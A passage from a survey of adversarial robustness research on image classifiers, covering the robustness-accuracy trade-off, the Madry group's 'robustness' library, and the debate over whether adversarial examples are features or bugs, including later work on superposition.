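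Work from 2026 has mostly refined existing robust models. Huang and colleagues trained classifiers to match a diffusion model's internal representations as well as to learn from its pictures, and reported consistent gains in both accuracies. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, proposed an add-on that classifies a picture by its distance from typical members of each class. The add-on's output can jump, which defeats ordinary gradient attacks, so Wang devised a new test. Its scores are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's.

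### The price in standard accuracy

Robust training lowered the 2017 CIFAR-10 network's standard accuracy by almost eight percentage points. Papers on robust models seldom report what a standard model of the same design achieves, so Bunzel collected those figures. On average, the robust CIFAR-10 models were 7.6 points less accurate than standard models with the same or a similar architecture. The gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet, at half the perturbation budget, and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. These averages may understate the loss of accuracy, because many robust models were trained on millions of additional images that weren't used to train the standard models.

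Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that such a loss can be unavoidable, and built a distribution in which it provably is. Each input has a label y, either +1 or −1, and two sorts of features:

- The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of d further features is a random number with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

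Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. One weak feature has the same sign as the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is correct more than 99% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 2η, or 0.06, against the label moves that mean to −0.03y, and the average then has the wrong sign more than 99% of the time. The attacker can't reverse the sign of x₁, because that would take a change larger than 1.

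The theorem covers every possible classifier. If an attacker may change each feature by at least 2η, a classifier with standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

δ · p / (1 − p)

For p = 0.95 the bound is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. In 100 unaltered inputs, for example, x₁ is wrong about five times, and in those cases the weak features point to the correct label. A classifier that makes only one error in 100 can follow x₁ in at most one of those five cases, or 20% of the time when x₁ and the weak features disagree. If an attacker reverses the weak features on every input, they disagree with x₁ in the 95 cases where x₁ is right, and the classifier gets at most 19 of those right. A classifier that uses only x₁ is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

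In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), David Stutz and colleagues objected to the example. An input with label +1 can happen to have x₁ = −1. After the attack, its weak features also point to −1, so by the distribution's own probabilities it most likely belongs to the other class. Under their definition, such an input is not a proper adversarial example, and a change in the classifier's answer is not an error. They acknowledged that other definitions may lead to other conclusions.

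Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues studied real pictures in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). If pictures from different classes always lie more than twice the budget apart, a classifier that assigns every input to the nearest class is both accurate and robust. In CIFAR-10's training set, even the closest pictures from different classes differ by about 0.21 in some pixel value, while twice a budget of 8/255 is only 0.063. Yang's group concluded that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification. But they showed only that a suitable classifier exists. Building it would require knowing where all the pictures of each class lie, including those nobody has collected.

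Other replies attribute the loss of accuracy to training. In 2020 Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues analysed a case where the best classifier is both accurate and robust, but adding perturbed examples to a small training set still makes the learned classifier less accurate. More data, including unlabelled data, removes this loss. Preetum Nakkiran showed in 2019 that for some tasks a simple classifier can be accurate, but only a more complex one can also be robust.

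The comparison by Wu and colleagues supports the limited-data explanation, since generated pictures raised both standard and robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues also varied a setting that controls how much weight training gives to robustness. Tripling it from 2 to 6 lowered standard accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1% and robust accuracy from 71.2% to 70.7%, whereas under a strict trade-off robust accuracy would have risen.

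The theorem proves that a trade-off can exist, but not that photographs have one, because its conclusion depends on an overlap between classes that Tsipras and his coauthors built in. The best evidence for some overlap in real images is the 727 pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues found people could not reliably recognise. To be robust at 8/255, a model has to keep the original label on some altered pictures that look like something else. This affects about 7% of the test set, so it may account for part of the shortfall in robust accuracy, but it doesn't explain why a model would misclassify unaltered pictures.

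### Gradients that people can read

Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training makes a model's gradients easier to interpret, a benefit unrelated to security. They plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel as an image. The image looks like random speckle for standard models but follows the object's edges for robust ones, without the processing researchers normally need to get a readable picture from a network.

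They then ran PGD with budgets far larger than those used in training. In one CIFAR-10 case, the ℓ2 budget was 4.7 instead of 0.314. The altered pictures for standard models looked like noisy copies of the originals, while those for robust models often looked like members of another class. Blending an original picture with its altered version gave a smooth and plausible sequence from one class to the other. Tsipras and his coauthors suggested that a robust model must be insensitive to changes that people also ignore, and so relies on patterns that people can see. The pictures are also evidence that the robustness is genuine, because PGD would not find such meaningful changes if the model only obscured its gradients.

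Santurkar and colleagues used this in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019). To generate a picture of a class, they started from a blurry random seed with roughly the colours and layout of that class, then used PGD to raise the classifier's score for it. With small changes to the objective, the same procedure filled in missing patches, sharpened low-resolution pictures, turned horses into zebras and made rough sketches look realistic. On ImageNet, the results reached an Inception score of 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading generator at the time. The Inception score is a common measure of generated images, but it is computed with a classifier, so it favours pictures made by maximizing a classifier's output. On CIFAR-10 the method scored below purpose-built generators, and today's diffusion models are much better at generating images. The more lasting result is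 that one classifier, trained only to resist small perturbations, could do all these tasks.

### Reusing robust models for new tasks

Transfer learning often means training a network on ImageNet and then adapting it to a task with fewer pictures. It is unrelated to the transfer of adversarial examples between models. Earlier studies had found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy usually adapt better, so robust models, which are less accurate on ImageNet, should have adapted worse.

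Hadi Salman, Madry and colleagues tested this in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020). They trained four network designs on ImageNet, each with a range of ℓ2 budgets from zero to 5, and adapted the trained networks to 12 other classification datasets, including aircraft, birds, cars, flowers and food. In separate experiments, they either froze the network and trained only a new final layer or continued training the whole network. They then measured standard accuracy on the new task, with no attacker involved.

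The robust models usually did better than the standard ones when the network was frozen, and matched or beat them when the whole network was retrained. They did so despite being much less accurate on ImageNet itself, where the accuracy of ResNet-50, a common design, fell from about 76% with standard training to about 63% at a budget of 3. Among models with the same robustness, higher ImageNet accuracy still helped. The best budget varied by dataset, and was larger for low-resolution pictures such as CIFAR-10's. Anyone using the method therefore has to try several budgets, which is practical mainly because the team released its trained models.

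### The "robustness" library

Much of this work ran on "robustness", the Python library that the group released in 2019. It builds on PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for neural networks. A user supplies a dataset, a network design and, for adversarial training, the type and size of the budget and the number and size of the PGD steps. For the standard datasets, a single command then trains or evaluates a model. Users can also call the same functions from their own programs and add new datasets, network designs or loss functions.

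The library is built around a wrapper for the network. When one option is switched on, the wrapper runs PGD on the input and classifies the result; otherwise, it behaves like an ordinary classifier. Training, testing and image synthesis all use this attack routine. To generate an image, the user sets a large perturbation budget and replaces the usual loss with one that rewards the desired class.

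The library includes ResNet-50 models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, trained either with standard training or for one of several ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets. The CIFAR-10 model trained for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 has 87% standard accuracy and about 53% robust accuracy under the library's own PGD test. RobustBench lists the same model's robust accuracy as about 49% under AutoAttack, a stricter test.

Madry's students used the library in most of their projects at the time, including some without adversarial training, and other researchers have used its models as baselines. The library no longer appears to be actively developed. Its main release, version 1.2.1, dates from 2020, and some of the same people have since built other tools, such as FFCV, a 2022 library that speeds up training by loading data faster. The code and models are still useful for reproducing the group's papers, though a new project may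 need to adapt them to current versions of PyTorch.

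## The claim that adversarial examples are features of the data, and the replies

Adversarial training made networks harder to fool but did not explain why standard networks are so easy to fool. Most explanations in early 2019 treated adversarial examples as accidents. Some theorists blamed high dimensions, because for certain kinds of data with thousands of values per input, any boundary between classes must pass close to a large share of the inputs. Others blamed overfitting, in which a network fits chance details of its training pictures, distorting its boundary. If overfitting was the cause, better training would eventually remove the problem.

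In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that the perturbations work because they change patterns that really predict the label. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so a faint texture can be as useful to a network as a tail or ears. People don't see the texture, and an attacker can reverse it with a small change to the image. On this account, a network could be vulnerable without having any technical fault.

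### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The formal definitions cover two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data.

- A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ. Its value then tends to have the same sign as the label.
- A useful feature is γ-robustly useful if E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, where δ ranges over the allowed perturbations. It still points towards the label after the worst of them.
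- A useful, non-robust feature is useful but fails the second test for every γ ≥ 0. An attacker can make it point, on average, to the wrong label.

The artificial dataset of Tsipras and colleagues has both robust and non-robust features. When an attacker shifts every feature by 0.06, the usefulness of the one strong feature falls only from 0.9 to 0.84, but the usefulness of the rescaled average of the weak features falls from about 0.95 to −0.95. Standard training rewards a model for using both the strong feature and the average, whereas adversarial training evaluates the model under attack, when relying on the average hurts its performance.

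### Pictures rebuilt from a robust model

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training pictures should let standard training produce a robust model. Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust model to choose which ones to keep. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For each training picture, say of a ship, they recorded the activations in the last layer before the class scores. They then took another training picture at random and changed its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps until it produced nearly the same activations. They labeled the rebuilt picture "ship". Anything left of the random starting picture was unrelated to that label, so only patterns the robust model used should predict it.

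As a control, they rebuilt the pictures from a standard model's activations. They then used standard training on each new dataset and tested the resulting networks on the original test set:

| Training | Unaltered pictures | ℓ2 budget 0.25 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, rebuilt from the robust model | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
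| Standard, rebuilt from the standard model | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training pictures thus gave networks some robustness under standard training. When the pictures were rebuilt starting from random noise, the network's accuracy under attack was 29.4% at the larger budget, and attacks of up to 2,500 PGD steps did not push it below 48% at the smaller one. Both datasets had the same effect on networks of other designs, so the pictures did not simply encode one network's parameters. But the networks were much less robust than adversarially trained ones. Part of the gap came from moving from rebuilt pictures to real ones. At a budget of 0.25, the network trained on noise-based pictures scored 62.5% on rebuilt test pictures and 48.3% on real ones.

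### Learning from wrong labels

The second experiment tested whether non-robust features are useful by themselves. Ilyas and colleagues picked a target class for each training picture and used PGD to alter the picture, within a small ℓ2 limit, so that a standard network assigned it to that class. They then relabelled the picture as the target class. To a person, the whole resulting dataset looks mislabelled. They trained new networks on it and tested them on ordinary pictures with correct labels. Restricted ImageNet, in the second column, is a set of larger photographs in nine groups of animals.

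| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-target version has lower scores but is the stricter test. With random targets, the visible object gives no information about the label, but the perturbation might slightly strengthen a visible cue for the target class, and a network could learn from that. With fixed targets, each image gets the label of the next class on the list, so deer are labelled "dog" and dogs are labelled "frog". Every picture labelled "dog" shows a deer with a faint perturbation towards "dog". A network that learned from visible shapes would label a real dog "frog" and score close to zero.

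The fixed-target network classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly and gave the shifted answer for 16.2%. When the group made the perturbations against a robust model instead, the new network classified only 5.8% correctly and gave the shifted answer for 65.5%. These perturbations evidently carried little that a network could use.

The same idea explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar data should learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features in one network will fool the others. To check this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on fixed-target pictures made against a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these pictures. The sample was small, but the prediction was specific and could have failed.

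### Two stretched clouds

The paper also analyses a case simple enough to solve, in which each class is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of points. The two clouds have the same shape and are centred on opposite sides of zero. The learner estimates the centre and the shape, then assigns a new point to the cloud more likely to have produced it.

Suppose the two clouds are centred at (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), with a standard deviation of 1 along the first axis and 0.05 along the second. The best classifier weights each coordinate by the first centre's value divided by the variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. A point at the first centre scores 1 + 4 = 5. An attacker who moves it by 0.2 towards the other centre along the first axis lowers the score to 4.8, but the same move along the second axis lowers it to −3 and changes the predicted class. The second coordinate is a non-robust feature because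 it is very informative but a small move can reverse it.

In this model, vulnerability comes from a mismatch between two measures of distance. The classifier measures a move relative to the spread of the data, while the attacker's ℓ2 budget counts every direction equally. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for a fixed total variance, the loss an attacker can add is smallest when the data are spread equally in all directions. For small budgets, robust training learns the true class centres but a more even spread than the data have, so the classifier relies less on directions in which the data vary little. Its gradient can then line up better with the line between the centres, which may help explain why people find robust models' gradients easier to read.

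### The Distill discussion

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper with the group's answers. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical commenters reproduced the mislabelled-picture results with their own code, and that no attempt at replication failed. The debate was therefore about how to interpret the results.

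Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much of the effect could come from visible cues. He trained a linear classifier on the relabelled datasets using only ten provably robust features. After training on random targets, it scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, so some robust information had leaked into those images. With fixed targets it scored 6.8%, below chance. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that concern about such leakage was one of their main reasons for building the fixed-target version.

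Goh's second comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), exposed a weakness in the definitions by constructing two features that fit them. The first combines many weak, fragile patterns, much as the group had in mind. The second mixes a useful, robust pattern with a useless, fragile one, so it counts as useful and non-robust even though its fragile part predicts nothing. The group conceded this but pointed out that such mixtures could not explain the fixed-target result. An attack would reverse only the useless part and leave the useful part attached to the wrong label, so a network trained on the altered pictures would fail on real ones.

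Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels without any perturbation. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to label the CIFAR-10 training pictures. A new network trained only on the 18,768 pictures that the first got wrong, with their wrong labels, reached 49.7% on the real test set. Another network, trained on pictures of clothing that a digit classifier had labelled, learned to read MNIST digits with 91% accuracy. Wallace concluded that the labels pass on the first model's knowledge, an indirect form of distillation. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the new network acquires the first one's features, but argued that it could not become accurate on real pictures unless those features were useful. If the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, its errors will teach that association,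 which also helps with real frogs. Wallace's results show that this kind of learning doesn't require perturbations, but perturbations could still carry useful information.

The most serious challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He changed PGD so that it pushed one network towards the target class while keeping ten similar networks on the correct answer. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the new attack fooled its intended network 98.6% of the time but transferred to a freshly trained one only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. He then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both attacks:

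| Perturbations (ℓ∞) | Correct answers on real pictures | Shifted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 2.5% | 75.9% |

A network trained on the new perturbations learned almost nothing about the true classes. Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile features. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel on these images, but changes of 0.01 fooled a ResNet-18 that had fitted nearly all the training labels, including the wrong ones.

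The group replied that it had never meant to rule out bugs. A footnote in the paper now says that vulnerability may also arise from other phenomena, and cites Nakkiran's examples. The group also noted that his perturbations do not transfer between networks, as its account of transfer predicts, and that networks trained on them do not learn to classify ordinary images. Its argument that networks trained on fixed-target pictures rely more on non-robust features than on visible ones was weaker. This held in its own ℓ2 experiment, but in Nakkiran's ℓ∞ replication with ordinary PGD, the networks gave the shifted answer more often than the correct one.

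The remaining comments were about more than small perturbations. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer saw the thesis as one case of a familiar problem, in which models rely on superficial correlations that stop holding when conditions change. They warned that adversarial training can make a model worse in other conditions, citing a fall in accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% on pictures with added fog. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that researchers should study a much broader set of changes.

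Reiichiro Nakano used a robust ResNet for style transfer, which redraws one picture in the style of another. The technique normally works with an older network called VGG and fails with ResNets, but it worked with the robust one. The group then found that VGG's first few layers, which the technique relies on, are almost as robust as those of the robust ResNet.

### What kind of pattern a non-robust feature is

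The 2019 experiments showed that non-robust features predict labels, but did not show what those features look like. They could be artefacts of a dataset, unrelated to the objects in it, or small parts of visible patterns, such as a cat's whiskers. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) trained networks on perturbed, relabelled pictures, so that the networks should learn only non-robust features. They then tested the networks on pictures rebuilt from robust models. A network that had learned only unrelated artefacts would do no better than chance on these pictures.

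On CIFAR-10, the random-target network scored 21% to 23% on these pictures. The fixed-target network, which rules out leakage, scored 11% to 14%, barely above the 10% from guessing. The evidence was stronger on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where the fixed-target network scored 22% to 24%, compared with 11% from guessing. Springer and colleagues concluded that at least some non-robust features are entangled with patterns people recognise. They also found that adversarial examples made with robust models transfer better.

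In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued for a stricter test, in which a real feature should help any method of learning from pictures, including methods that use no labels. They trained networks on rebuilt pictures in four ways: with labels, by matching altered copies of a picture, by filling in hidden patches, and by removing noise. They compared each network's accuracy with that of one trained by the same method on ordinary pictures. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, networks trained on pictures rebuilt from a robust model kept 79% of the normal accuracy, compared with 31% for pictures rebuilt from a standard model. Adversarial examples transferred well between network designs trained with labels, but poorly between methods of learning.

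Li and colleagues called non-robust features shortcuts rather than real features. The dispute is partly about the word "feature". Under the 2019 definition, a pattern only has to predict the label to count as one, so a method that never sees labels is unlikely to pick out a faint one from a picture full of stronger patterns. The finding on transfer is more damaging because it narrows the 2019 explanation. Two networks need a similar training objective, as well as similar data, to share weaknesses.

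### Superposition

Work from 2025 attributes adversarial examples to how the network represents features. A network can represent more features than it has neurons through superposition, in which each feature has its own direction in the space of activations and the directions overlap. Because of the overlap, activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference is usually harmless because few features are active at once, but an attacker can slightly change many of them so that their small effects add up.

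Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on toy networks that represent 100 features with 20 hidden units. When the features were made rarer, the networks packed in more of them and generally became more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced the packing. Gorton and Lewis also studied real networks, using the robust ResNet-18 models that Madry's group had released. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many rarely active features, reconstructed the activations of the more robust models more accurately, as one would expect if those models had less superposition. But this measure is indirect, and Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in a real network and measure the effect on its robustness.

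In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) derived the best attack on a small linear network from the overlap between its features. PGD found perturbations that pointed in almost the same direction, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical and random directions score 0. The rate at which attacks transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike. Image classifiers with a deliberately narrow layer also showed the predicted structure.

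Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. The two-cloud model supports them, because its classifier is easy to fool even though it has only two inputs and two weights, so nothing overlaps. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that a formula for an attack through overlapping features does not by itself show that superposition causes the vulnerability. The two accounts can both be true, since superposition concerns how a network stores patterns and the 2019 thesis concerns which patterns the data make useful for it to learn.

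### Separating features from bugs

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common each kind of adversarial example is. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points. They count an adversarial example as exploiting features of the data if it also changes the copies' combined answer, and as a bug of the attacked network alone if it leaves that answer almost unchanged.

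For a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, 64% of successful attacks counted as bugs by the loosest threshold when the ℓ∞ budget was 1/255. The share fell to 40% at 3/255, 15% at 5/255 and 0.2% at the usual 8/255. Bugs therefore need smaller changes, but PGD mostly exploits features once the budget is large enough. The two kinds also respond to different defenses. Sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a network to keep its loss low when its parameters shift slightly, cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64% to 28%. It did not increase the average perturbation needed to manipulate features, whereas adversarial training roughly quadrupled it.

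The method assumes that weaknesses shared by several copies come from the data. Copies of one design could also share a weakness because they store features in similar ways, so the "features" category may include some effects of superposition. But the relabelling experiment gives independent support. Networks trained on perturbations that the copies resisted scored 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones, while those trained on ordinary PGD perturbations scored 62.0% and 33.4%.

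### Which claims of 2019 survive

Those last two figures also replicate the central result, seven years later. Standard attacks change patterns that help classify real pictures, and no later experiment has overturned this. The explanation of transfer also still holds for networks with similar training objectives.

The claim about rebuilt pictures has fared worse. Li and colleagues measured 18.9% robust accuracy for a network trained on such pictures, close to the original 21.9%, under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. But Crawford and colleagues found that, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a network trained this way had only 2.0% robust accuracy, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. They traced the gap to non-robust features that the network had relearned from the rebuilt pictures, which were supposed to exclude them. Changing the data can therefore give some robustness, but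 nobody has completely separated robust features from non-robust ones.

The paper's claim that fixing bugs will not be enough to eliminate adversarial examples still holds. The broadest reading of its title, that adversarial examples are never bugs, is false, and the group rejected that reading within three months.
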